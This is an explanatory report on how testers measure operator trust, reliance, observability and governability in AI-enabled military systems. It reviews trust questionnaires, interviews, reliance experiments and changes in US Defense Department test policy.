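# Measuring operator trust, observability and governability of AI-enabled systems

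## What is measured, and why testing the machine alone is not enough

An AI-enabled system is a product, vehicle, weapon or software tool in which an AI model performs at least one function. Its operator is the person who uses or supervises it while it works. The operator and system form a human-machine team when they pursue the same goal and coordinate their actions. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) observes that testing has concentrated on the performance and reliability of the machine and neglected how it works with its operators, which may affect its performance.

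Suppose an army buys a self-driving supply vehicle. Its developers trained the driving model on dry roads and open tracks, where it passed every test. An operator who has watched forty runs without a fault sends it through a flooded wood at dusk, leaves it in control and turns to the radio. The model classifies standing water as firm ground, and the vehicle drives in. Every figure in the test report may have been correct, but the report did not cover what the operator would believe about the vehicle, how much of its difficulty the operator could see, or how long it would take to stop it.

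### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is the operator's confidence in the vehicle. Trustworthiness is how well the vehicle deserved that confidence in that wood, and reliance is leaving it in control. In a widely used 2004 review, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions matter for measurement because, if the outcome is certain or failure has no consequences, a high questionnaire rating reflects some kind of approval but hardly trust in this sense.

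Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, report more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology alone. They add one in which the person gives the system power over some of their goals, believing that they could not have done better on their own. This definition makes delegation part of trust. Lee and See's definition is more convenient for a tester because it separates the attitude from the act, and either can occur without the other. An overloaded operator may accept a machine's output because they have no time to check it. In some of the experiments that Razin and Alexander review, people under stress followed a robot into danger even though they did not trust it.

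The official American guidance is less precise on this point. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) counts trust as properly calibrated when an operator's reliance matches the system's performance. By that standard, an operator who relied on the vehicle at the right moments only because they were exhausted would have well-calibrated trust.

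Trustworthiness is a property of the system, but it varies with the goal, the surroundings and the risk. Razin and Alexander give the example of a system that performs one task with 93 percent accuracy when the operator needs it to perform another. Despite its accuracy, the system is unsuitable for that user and that task.

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley introduced the standard terms for inappropriate reliance on automation in 1997. Misuse means relying on automation when it is not reliable enough to justify doing so, and does not imply bad intent. Disuse means neglecting automation that would have helped. The operator in the flooded wood misuses the vehicle. A colleague who once saw it stall in a ford and has since driven every mile by hand, even on dry roads, is an example of disuse.

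Raising trust would help the colleague but make the first operator worse. Evaluators therefore aim for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with what the system can do in the situation at hand. An average can't show whether trust is calibrated. If the vehicle makes 90 runs on roads, where it succeeds 99 percent of the time, and 10 through water, where it succeeds 10 percent of the time, its overall success rate is about 90 percent. An operator who expects nine successes in ten everywhere is right on average, but a little too cautious on roads and far too confident in water.

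A documented military counterpart comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where the American Patriot air and missile defence system intercepted all nine of the ballistic missiles it engaged but also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three aircrew. According to Razin and Alexander, pre-war testing had included a few intercept tests against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated trajectories. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that none of those tests had included. The crews had the time and the means to examine the tracks and halt the engagements, but their training had taught them to trust the system instead of questioning it. The case shows that a true record of success can contribute to overtrust, but not how much of the blame belongs to overtrust, because many other factors contributed and removing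 any one of them would have prevented the deaths.

Razin and Alexander also cite crashes of Tesla cars under automated driving, but the inference there is weaker because a crash count doesn't measure what the drivers believed. They are more convincing on incentives, noting that vendors gain from maximum trust, while testers have to establish whether the system warrants it.

### Observability and governability

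Observability began as a term in control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems. A system is observable if its outputs over some finite period are enough to determine its internal state. A linear system with n state variables x, dynamics dx/dt = Ax and sensor outputs y = Cx is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. For example, a vehicle moving along a line at constant speed has two state variables, position and speed. The system is observable with a position sensor, because successive positions also give the speed. It is not observable with only a speedometer, because speed readings don't reveal the vehicle's position.

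A human operator has to work out the system's state from a display while busy. A complete log may make the vehicle fully observable to an engineer the next morning without giving its driver any information in time to use it. Matthew Johnson and colleagues applied the idea of observability to human-robot teamwork in the 2010s with "coactive design", a method that starts from how team members depend on one another. Its requirements are observability (each member can see the relevant state of the others), predictability (each can foresee the others' actions well enough to plan around them) and directability (each can influence what the others do). For testing, it is convenient to include predictability in observability, which then means how well an operator can tell from the system's output what it is doing, why, and what it will do next.

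Two properties of the operator matter here: a mental model, which is the operator's working idea of how the system behaves, and situation awareness, which is a correct grasp of what is happening and what comes next. An excellent display can still leave a driver with the false belief that the vehicle always stops at water. More information does not reliably help either. Razin and Alexander cite research in which explanations increased workload, confused users or encouraged over-reliance, and they point out that when a poor system is transparent, well-calibrated trust is lower. In their view, understanding what the system is for and when it can be expected to do it matters more to an operator than knowing exactly how it works.

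The idea of governability comes from policy. In February 2020, the US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI, requiring its systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last calls for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and for the "ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The principle sets no time limit, so testers have to set one. A stop command that takes four seconds is useless if the vehicle reaches the water in three. It also makes sense to test controls other than the off switch, since an operator may want to cap the speed or redraw the route without ending the mission. For testing, governability is how well people can direct, limit, interrupt and switch off a system in time to affect the outcome. The Patriot crews could have halted the launch or destroyed the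 interceptors in flight, but they did neither, so a test of the controls alone would have missed the failure.

### Learnability, usability and adaptability

Learnability is how quickly a new operator reaches a stated standard of performance. Usability is how effectively, efficiently and comfortably the intended users can do stated tasks. Adaptability is how well the operator and system together keep performing when the system, tasks or conditions change.

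The supply vehicle could fail on any one of these and do well on the others. If experienced drivers handle it easily in all weathers, but recruits need six weeks to reach the standard when the army has allowed five days, the failure is one of learnability alone. If recruits qualify on time and cope with new terrain, but entering a route in gloves takes twenty taps on a small screen even after long practice, the failure is one of usability. The flooded wood is a failure of adaptability, even if the vehicle was quick to learn and pleasant to use on every road its developers had in mind. A software update that changed the vehicle's braking could cause the same kind of failure on a dry road.

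Observability and governability can also fail separately. The stop command may work instantly while the display never shows that it is needed, or a clear warning may appear too late for any command to help. Each fault has its own remedy, such as longer operator training, a new screen, more training data or a faster brake. A single score for "human factors" would not show which remedy the army should pay for.

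### Who asks for these tests

In May 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) announced four testing frameworks. They cover AI models, human-systems integration (the fit between a system and its users), the integration of components, and operational testing (testing under realistic mission conditions). The office arranged the human-systems framework's 13 concepts along the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop familiar to American officers. In February 2025, the Department of Defense added these concepts, with a recommended action for each, to its guidebook for developmental testing, the testing done while a system is still being built.

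| Stage | Concept | What testers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and orient | Mental models | Check how well operators' ideas of the system predict its behaviour |
| | Boundary awareness | Evaluate what operators know of its limits |
| | Situation awareness | Use measures beyond self-report |
| | Information: objectivity | Compare its accuracy and uncertainty with operators' needs |
| | Information: utility | Test whether it helps operators complete their tasks |
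| | Information: interpretability | Measure understanding during realistic workload spikes |
| | Explainable AI | Measure the effect of explanations on decisions and mission performance |
| Decide | Trust and reliance | Measure trust across conditions and compare it with system performance |
| | Emergence | Run free-play tests and follow up unexpected behaviour |
| | Workload | Measure it in normal and abnormal conditions |
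| Act | Function allocation | Require programmes to submit their division of tasks for evaluation |
| | Usability | Examine subsystems first, then the whole |
| | Training quality | Assess it on representative troops, not engineers, contractors or "golden" crews |

Governability, learnability and adaptability have no rows of their own, so testers have to cover them by combining related entries such as function allocation, training quality and emergence. CDAO acknowledged that no off-the-shelf instruments existed for measuring explainable AI or emergence, and that several other concepts needed new survey scales.

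The frameworks and the guidebook are advisory, but the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), effective 9 December 2024, is binding. Manuals set the department's requirements, which guidebooks explain how to meet, according to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. Manual 5000.101 requires operational testers to evaluate the five ethical principles, including governability, as well as usability and human-machine integration, and to use the results in judging a system. It does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, for which the department considered its test procedures immature. This gap is now sizeable. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reports that the military's AI projects already include agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself.

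In 2023 the Pentagon's research and engineering office and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University founded the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). At the time, there were "no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI systems", according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*. CaTE was set up to develop such measures, and methods for showing that a system is trustworthy before troops receive it. As part of CaTE, an Army armaments laboratory was to write the standards for AI-enabled weapons, and it later ran trials with soldiers, as Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues describe in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*.

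Testers must still follow the manual in late 2026, unless the department has since amended it. CDAO's announcement of its frameworks was still online in July, and GAO says the ethical principles remain the basis of the department's responsible-AI policy, although a January 2026 strategy emphasizes speed.

The offices behind the documents have changed far more. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered cuts at the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees operational testing across the services. The tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts that May, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Remaining staff told GAO that they had too many programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons might reach troops with undocumented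 shortfalls. Their colleagues had just lost their jobs, which may have affected their views, but the fall in headcount is consistent with their concerns. Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that the office had removed all its public reports from its website by the end of August 2026.

CDAO stopped reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary in August 2025, when the department placed it under the research and engineering chief. Its responsible-AI office had filled three of ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The department now has more written guidance on testing people together with AI than it had in 2023, but fewer officials to check whether anyone follows it.

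### Behaviour, surveys and interviews

CDAO lists three kinds of measures for the 13 concepts: behavioural tests, surveys and interviews with users. In a trial of the supply vehicle, behavioural tests would record when the driver took over and how long the vehicle took to stop. Surveys before and after the run would measure how much the driver trusted the vehicle. An interview might reveal that the driver had mistaken a flashing icon for a low-battery warning.

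Each family of measures misses something. Behavioural measures show that operators rely on a system, but not why. Surveys capture only what people are consciously aware of, so Razin and Alexander recommend combining them with behavioural and physiological measures to check whether people who say they trust a system also act as if they do. Interviews supply reasons, but they take place after the event, when people already know how the run ended.

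The combination is most useful when all the measures come from the same runs and testers tie them to the same mission outcome. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, this is because operating conditions affect a system's performance partly through its users, and testers who understand how this happens can tell which human problems to fix first. For example, two supply runs might end in the same flooded hollow. In one, the driver reported high trust, never glanced at the terrain display, and explained afterwards that the vehicle had always stopped before. In the other, the driver reported low trust, saw the water and pressed stop, but the vehicle slid in anyway. The mission log would record two identical failures, though the first calls for better training or a better warning and the second for better brakes.

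## Questionnaires and interviews about trust

Most publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of 89 percent. Many researchers write their own questionnaire or use a single question, which is quick but makes results hard to compare, and usually nobody has checked whether the questions measure trust. Of the human-robot studies reviewed in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), only about a fifth used a validated instrument.

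### Building and validating a scale

A trust scale is a set of statements, or items, that people rate, usually from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 7. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) describes a minimal scale that asks only whether people trust the machine and whether they are prepared to rely on it. Longer scales exist because every item also measures something other than trust. For example, a driver might rate the supply vehicle low on dependability because it steers badly or its battery runs flat. Averaging several items with different flaws brings out what they have in common.

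Scale developers draft items from a theory of trust or from the words people use for it, then ask experts whether the items are clear and relevant. Items that suit one machine may be useless for another. One of the scales in *Metrics for Explainable AI* concerns software that searched aerial photographs for camouflaged soldiers. Another was meant for medical instruments, but all its items are about the health-care provider.

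The developers then give the draft to a large sample and use factor analysis to see which answers rise and fall together. In the simplest model, a person's standardised answer to item i is

xᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ

where F is the person's level of the hidden attitude (the factor), λᵢ is the item's loading, or how strongly it reflects that attitude, and eᵢ is everything else. If the model is right, the correlation between two items equals the product of their loadings, so two items with loadings of 0.8 should correlate at 0.64. When some items correlate strongly with each other but weakly with the rest, a single factor can't reproduce the pattern and the developers need another. Exploratory factor analysis looks for such groups in the data. Confirmatory factor analysis tests a grouping that the researchers specified beforehand. In both cases the researchers name the factors after reading the items,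 and they can get the name wrong.

Reliability is consistency, most often the consistency of the items with each other. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For k standardised items with an average correlation of r, it is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, Razin and Feigh (2023) recommend an alpha above 0.7 for an experimental scale and above 0.8 for an established one, but below 0.95, since a higher value suggests that the items repeat each other. Alpha rises with the number of items. At an average correlation of 0.3, three items give 0.56 and twelve give 0.84. A high alpha doesn't prove that the items measure trust, since twelve questions about a vehicle's paintwork could score just as well.

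Developers test a trust scale against other measures. Scores should correlate with related attitudes, but not so closely that the two are indistinguishable. They should also be higher for a good system than for a bad one and predict what people do. Data on behaviour are the hardest to obtain, so researchers often settle for what people say they would do.

### The main instruments

The most widely used scale is a 12-item checklist that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. They asked participants to rate how closely various words related to trust and distrust, and how similar pairs of words were, then turned the resulting clusters into items. Five items express distrust ("The system is deceptive") and seven express trust ("I am confident in the system"). People answer each item from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Researchers traditionally score the checklist by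 reversing the five distrust items and averaging all twelve.

The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which Heather Wojton and colleagues published in 2020, has nine items and two factors: how well people feel they understand the system and how well they think it performs. The developers tested it on civilian and military-affiliated samples. The understanding items record whether operators believe they know the system's limits, so an operator whose mental model is wrong about those limits can still give the top rating.

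Twelve items, or even nine, are too many to answer repeatedly during a task. McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, therefore cut the Jian checklist to three statements about having confidence in the AI, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. They first gave the full checklist to 540 American adults who had read short descriptions of AI products, such as a self-driving car, a phone-plan adviser and a medical app. Some descriptions showed the product performing well or acting fairly, and others showed it performing badly or acting unfairly. Average trust in the good and bad versions differed by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, a very large effect. Higher scores mostly went with a general willingness to trust machines, but mostly not with a willingness to trust other people.

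McGrath and colleagues then made a short form from the items that did best on four statistics, and gave either that or the long form to 362 new participants. Both forms separated good systems from bad, and both predicted whether people said they would follow the AI's advice. The second result is less informative, because one of the four statistics was an item's correlation with those same stated intentions. The short form's alpha was 0.97, above Razin and Feigh's ceiling. With three items, this implies an average correlation of about 0.92, so participants were in effect answering the same question three times. That may be acceptable for a quick reading during a mission, but it suggests that a single item would do almost as well, and the team plans to report on one.

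### Is distrust just low trust?

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one continuum because the two sets of ratings had a correlation of about −0.95. But people were rating words, so the correlation shows that they regard "trust" and "distrust" as opposites in meaning, which doesn't establish that someone's trust and distrust of a particular machine are also opposites.

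Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 American adults. Each watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, in which one system behaved well and the other badly. In the bad versions, the chatbot called the sky brown and the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. After each video, participants filled in the Jian checklist, with "AI" in place of "system".

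A model with one factor fitted the answers poorly. Its comparative fit index, which should be at least 0.95, was 0.887, and its RMSEA, a measure of error that should be below 0.06, was 0.157. With separate factors for trust and distrust, the figures improved to 0.952 and 0.103, though the RMSEA was still too high. Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, or about −0.77 after correcting for unreliability in both scores, which is still well short of −1. Pleasant feelings also correlated much more strongly with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17).

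On this evidence, Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report two scores and never combine them. They give the example of someone who has learned to trust a chatbot with poems but distrust its scientific references. On a single scale, this person might score near the middle, like someone who has never used a chatbot and has no opinion. The example is weaker than it seems because the person's two attitudes concern different tasks, and an evaluator could capture both with an ordinary one-dimensional scale by asking about each task separately.

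Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the items could also explain the statistics. All the distrust items are worded negatively, and people sometimes misread or skip over negative statements, which alone can make the items cluster. A habit of agreeing with everything would have a similar effect, since it raises both scores and so weakens the negative correlation between them. McGrath and colleagues found the same two groups of items and could not rule out a wording effect either, and they kept the single score. In one of their analyses, the item about being wary of the system fell between the two groups, which makes sense because a good operator may well trust a machine and stay wary of it.

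The dispute would matter most if trust and distrust scores predicted different behaviour. Scharowski and colleagues propose checking whether high distrust predicts reliance better than low trust does. Until somebody shows that it does, reporting both scores is safer, because readers can combine them later but cannot separate a published average. The Army Research Laboratory (2024) has reanalysed existing human-machine trust data, treating trust and distrust as separate factors.

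### Does the checklist push answers upward?

In 2019 Robert Gutzwiller and colleagues raised the possibility that the Jian checklist has a positive bias. Its layout gives some grounds for concern, because the five distrust items always come first and may affect answers to the seven trust items that follow. Having more trust items than distrust items also slightly raises the scores of people who tend to agree with statements. If a cooperative soldier agrees with every statement one point more strongly than they really feel, the seven trust items add seven points, the five reversed distrust items take away five, and the average over twelve items rises by about 0.17.

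The videos in the Scharowski experiment provide a rough check for upward bias in the ratings. On the seven trust items, the chatbot that got everything right averaged 4.57 and the one that got everything wrong averaged 2.00. For the cars, the figures were 4.10 and 2.06. People gave the bad systems low marks and did not overpraise the good ones. This rules out a large upward bias in that setting but not a modest one, and testers usually have to interpret modest differences. Comparing two versions of a system is fairly safe if everyone answers the same items in the same order, but a fixed pass mark, such as an average of 5 out of 7, is much harder to defend.

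### Do the scales measure one thing?

Razin and Feigh compared the best-validated trust questionnaires and matched up their terminology. They hypothesise that the questionnaires' various factors are parts of a common psychological model, and that researchers have been giving different names to the same parts.

In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) reanalysed four experiments in which 129 students flew a simple flight simulator with the help of an imperfect alarm. The students filled in both the Jian checklist and a scale by Eric Chancey and colleagues, which follows Lee and See's theory and covers what the automation does, how it works and why its designers built it. Overall scores on the two were only weakly related. The Jian trust items predicted all three Chancey factors to a small or moderate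 degree, but the distrust items predicted none of them.

The choice of scale even changed the results of individual experiments. In one, students doing three tasks at once instead of two reported more trust on the Jian checklist but not on the Chancey scale. In another, a heavier workload lowered trust only on the Chancey scale. Chancey is one of the paper's authors, and all the data come from one laboratory and one type of alarm, so other teams should repeat the comparison.

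These findings are compatible with Razin and Feigh, since facets of one attitude can be only loosely connected, as strength and endurance are in fitness. But they do mean that trust questionnaires are not interchangeable. If one contractor uses the Jian checklist and a competitor uses the Chancey scale, their scores are not comparable.

### The Army's soldier questionnaire

The Army armaments laboratory that worked for CaTE doubted that any of the general scales suited weapons. Mezzacappa and colleagues point out that developers validated the scales mainly on civilians, or on young military personnel with little experience of soldiers' operations, and that battle adds stress and lethal consequences. For example, one distrust item on the Jian checklist is about whether the system's actions will have a harmful outcome, but a weapon is meant to cause harm.

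The laboratory wrote its own questionnaire for a table-top exercise in which soldiers planned attacks with armed robots and drones. A major and a sergeant first class at West Point advised on the content. The questions centred on actions that could get people killed: staying concealed, not shooting friendly troops, giving covering fire, guarding a flank, and carrying out kill orders without micromanagement. Soldiers could say whether they would prefer the AI or a "battle buddy" and explain why. Some questions used a scale from 1 to 5, and others were true-or-false or asked for a short written answer.

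The comparison with a battle buddy is a good idea because it replaces an abstract rating with a choice that soldiers understand. But Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust". Their factor analysis of data from a simulator trial and two field events extracted four factors. They interpreted three as the device's functioning and adherence to the mission plan, its negligence or danger, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust, but with negative loadings.

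A minus sign matters little by itself, because the direction of a factor is arbitrary and an analyst can reverse it. The grouping is more worrying. The questions that mentioned trust most favourably formed a separate group from the questions about function, danger and comrades. Those concrete questions may measure something other than trust, or the soldiers may have read the trust questions in an unexpected way. The small sample may also explain the result, since another group of soldiers might have produced different factors. The three events involved 67 soldiers, whereas Scharowski and colleagues aimed for at least 700 responses for each version of each system.

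Mezzacappa and colleagues suspect that confusing and double-barrelled questions contributed. A double-barrelled item contains two claims but allows one answer, as in "The robot follows the plan and keeps my squad safe." Three soldiers who all think the robot follows the plan but leads them into danger might give three different answers: 3 as a compromise, 5 for the plan, or 1 for the danger. The item then correlates with questions about both planning and safety, which blurs the boundary between their factors. Splitting it into two items solves the problem. Experienced developers also write double-barrelled items. In one item of the Jian checklist, people rate their suspicion of the system's "intent, action, or outputs" all at once.

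The laboratory plans to revise the questionnaire. It published a disappointing result, which is useful because a program office with a deadline might instead have averaged the answers and reported a trust score.

### Rating the system's features

Other researchers have asked people to judge specific properties of the system. The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) is a checklist of nine criteria. A team of American officials and private-sector analysts adapted it in 2019 from the standards that US intelligence agencies apply to written analysis. The criteria include whether the system identifies its sources, explains its uncertainty, considers alternatives and shows its logic. Users rate the system from 1 to 4 on each criterion, for a total between 9 and 36.

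Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, built two tools to test MAST. Facewise compared the photograph on an identity document with a picture of the traveller to determine whether they showed the same person. READIT summarised and sorted news reports for intelligence analysts. Each tool had one version designed to score well on MAST and a plainer one designed to score badly. For example, the first version of Facewise displayed its confidence and offered details of its training data, while the plainer one gave little more than the match result.

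The researchers analysed data from 146 airport security officers who used Facewise and 23 intelligence analysts who used READIT, each of whom saw only one version.

| Average result | Facewise, rich | Facewise, plain | READIT, rich | READIT, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST total (9–36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Trust, Jian checklist (1–7) | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | report score 2.82 | report score 3.33 |

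The officers trusted the richer version of Facewise significantly more on the Jian checklist, but not on the Chancey scale. With it, they took two seconds longer on each pair of faces and were not significantly more accurate. The analysts trusted the richer version of READIT more and wrote lower-quality reports with it, but with so few analysts, neither difference was statistically significant.

MAST ratings accounted for 31 to 37 percent of the variation in the officers' trust scores, depending on the scale, and about 60 percent of the variation in the analysts'. Salehi and colleagues take this as support for MAST. But the participants filled in all the questionnaires in one sitting, so anyone who simply liked the tool could have rated it highly on all of them.

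The algorithm was right on more than 95 percent of the 40 easy pairs of faces and about 60 percent of the 40 hard ones. Alone, it would have scored about 78 percent overall, and the officers did no better with its help. The extra features raised their trust in the algorithm, although it was equally accurate in both versions. Salehi and colleagues did not examine whether that trust was calibrated, so their results cannot show which group's level of trust was more appropriate. But a developer who treated the higher trust score as an improvement would have seen no gain in accuracy.

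Several of the same researchers have since moved to an instrument that takes account of the task. In *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems*, Lee, Chiou and colleagues (2025) have people rate the machine's "responsivity", meaning how well it supports human needs beyond its basic function. One item is whether the machine detects that its human partner has missed relevant information. The score depends on how useful people think this would be for the job and how often they think the machine does it. A machine gets a low mark if it rarely does something useful, but it can be rated excellent even if it never does something that is irrelevant to the job.

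To test the instrument, the team designed an experiment in which 110 members of the public search hundreds of news documents for a terrorist threat, using either a more responsive or a less responsive language model. In pilot data, participants rated the more responsive version higher, and rewording the items to fit the task made them easier to interpret. Participants also appeared to be copying and pasting their responses. One aim of the experiment is to find out whether the ratings predict how well people work with the model.

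### Critical-incident interviews

All these instruments limit people to topics that the developers thought of. Stephen Dorton and Samantha Harper's 2022 study of intelligence analysts used a more open interview method, the critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan described in 1954. The interviewer asks the person to describe a real event and bases further questions on it.

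*Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)* (Dorton and Stanley, 2023) gives a shortened version of the interview, published for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The interviewer asks the person to think of an AI tool they really trust or really don't trust, then asks whether a particular event made them feel that way. Background questions cover the person's training, the tool's tasks and how serious a mistake would be, rated from 1 to 10. The person then describes the event in their own words, which takes up most of the interview's 30 to 45 minutes. Afterwards the interviewer asks whether it was clear why the AI acted as it did, and how the person's behaviour towards it changed.

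Interviewees gave reasons for their trust or distrust that no trust scale would have revealed. MITRE's *ELATE v1.2* (2024) quotes some of Dorton and Harper's interviews. Users of a mapping tool that coloured areas red, yellow and green believed its output was correct, but they lost trust in it because they could not tell whether red meant that people should never go there or only that they should be more careful. Another person had gained confidence in a poor algorithm because it "consistently gives results that are imperfect", which provided a way to check that it was working. On the Jian checklist, the mapping tool might well score high on reliability and low on confidence. The developers would then see a middling average and would not learn that the map lacked a clear legend.

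In one of their eight interviews, Dorton and Stanley learned of a fault in observability and how it was fixed. A user recalled that a new display had left out the raw data. Experienced users were furious because they had relied on small signals in those data to spot what the AI was missing, and the developers put the data back.

Dorton and Stanley combined their interviews with earlier published cases and 30 reports from a public database of AI incidents. They extracted 101 lessons and merged the duplicates, which left 53 topics for developers to discuss. They agreed on the topics through discussion, without coding the material independently. The method is good for finding out what can go wrong but poor for estimating how often it does, because people remember dramatic events better than a slow build-up of confidence, and most of the incidents concern lost trust. Dorton and Stanley rightly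 make no claim about how common any problem is.

### When to ask, and about what

Timing limits what even a well-built questionnaire can record. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used a scale with an alpha of 0.95, but warned that answers given after the event may miss moment-to-moment changes in trust. The driver of the supply vehicle might lose all confidence at the edge of the water and regain it when the vehicle stops. A rating at the end of the run would not separate the loss from the recovery. Three short questions at the water's edge would better capture the driver's trust at that point, but they would interrupt the driver at the worst time and might alert them to the danger.

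Self-report cannot establish what people will do. *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (Petkac, Sato and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving-simulator study in which the subjective and objective measures diverged. Questionnaires work well for comparing groups, versions or conditions, provided that the wording stays the same. If drivers rate their trust in the vehicle at 6 out of 7 both on dry roads and in flooded woods, the tester can ask them in an interview why they expect it to cope with water.

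## Experiments on when operators rely on the system

In a reliance experiment, people do a task with a system that is sometimes wrong and that they are free to ignore. Researchers log what each person does and compare how much they relied on the system with how reliable it was. This avoids the main weakness of questionnaires, which depend on people describing their own attitudes, but researchers still have to interpret the logs.

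### What the log records

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, define five behaviours that their employer, the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, recommends measuring in flight. Compliance is acting on the system's recommendations. Delegation is letting it handle a task the operator could do by hand. Intervention is overriding it or taking manual control, even when it is right. Reliance, in this narrow sense, is not trying to override it, even when it makes mistakes. Response time is how long the operator takes to act after a prompt or alert.

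A driver delegates by switching on the supply vehicle's self-driving mode unprompted, and complies by taking a detour the vehicle suggests. Response time is the hardest of the five to interpret. A driver may accept a detour within a second because they trust the vehicle, because the detour is obviously right, or because they want the message off the screen.

Researchers do not use "reliance" and "compliance" consistently. In their experiment, Ranes and colleagues define reliance as the time the automation was on, and compliance as switching it on after a prompt. Anyone comparing two reports therefore has to check first how each one defines the terms.

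### Accepting right and wrong advice

None of these behaviours is good or bad until the tester knows whether the system was right. For a system that gives advice, two rates matter:

H = right recommendations accepted ÷ all right recommendations

F = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations

A high F indicates over-reliance, and a low H indicates under-reliance. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity:

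d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z(p) is the value below which a proportion p of the standard normal distribution lies. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate has a d′ of zero, whatever that rate is.

Suppose an operator has to decide in 200 cases whether a vehicle is hostile, yes or no, with advice from an AI.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | 144 | 28 | 172 |
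| Operator rejects | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The operator accepts 86 percent of the advice from an AI that is right 80 percent of the time. Comparing only these totals could make the operator's reliance look appropriate, even though the operator accepts 90 percent of right advice (H) and 70 percent of wrong advice (F), which gives a d′ of only 0.76. Because there are just two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice produces the right one. The team therefore gets 144 + 12 = 156 of 200 cases right, or 78 percent. This is below the 80 percent the AI would have scored alone, because the operator corrects 12 of the AI's errors but rejects 16 of its right answers.

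Even an exact match between the totals would not show that the operator accepted the correct recommendations. An operator who accepted 160 recommendations at random would on average accept 128 correct ones and 32 wrong ones, and the team would score 68 percent. The score could range from 60 to 100 percent, depending on which 160 the operator accepted.

Sensitivity also limits how much the team can gain from a change in the operator's trust. If right and wrong advice produce overlapping normal curves of equal width in the operator's judgement, as is usually assumed, an operator with a d′ of 0.76 does best by accepting about 99 percent of the right advice and 93 percent of the wrong. The team would then score 80.4 percent. Telling this operator to trust the AI more would raise the score by about two points, and any further improvement would require the operator to get better at distinguishing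 right advice from wrong.

### What the operator would have done alone

The table leaves out what the operator thought before seeing the advice. Someone who ignored the AI completely, but happened to agree with it in 172 cases, would produce exactly the same numbers. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer once alone and again after the advice. They count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ, and calculate two proportions:

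Relative AI reliance = cases in which the operator starts wrong, gets right advice and switches to it ÷ all cases in which the operator starts wrong and gets right advice

Relative self-reliance = cases in which the operator starts right, gets wrong advice and stands firm ÷ all cases in which the operator starts right and gets wrong advice

Suppose the operator in the example was right in 140 cases before seeing any advice.

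| First answer | Advice | Cases | Final answer agrees with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 20 |

Relative AI reliance is 24 out of 40 and relative self-reliance is 12 out of 20, so both are 60 percent. For the person who ignored the AI, the figures would be 0 and 100 percent. The new table also shows that, in 20 of the 28 cases where the operator accepted a wrong recommendation, they had already made the same mistake unaided. The AI misled them in only the other eight.

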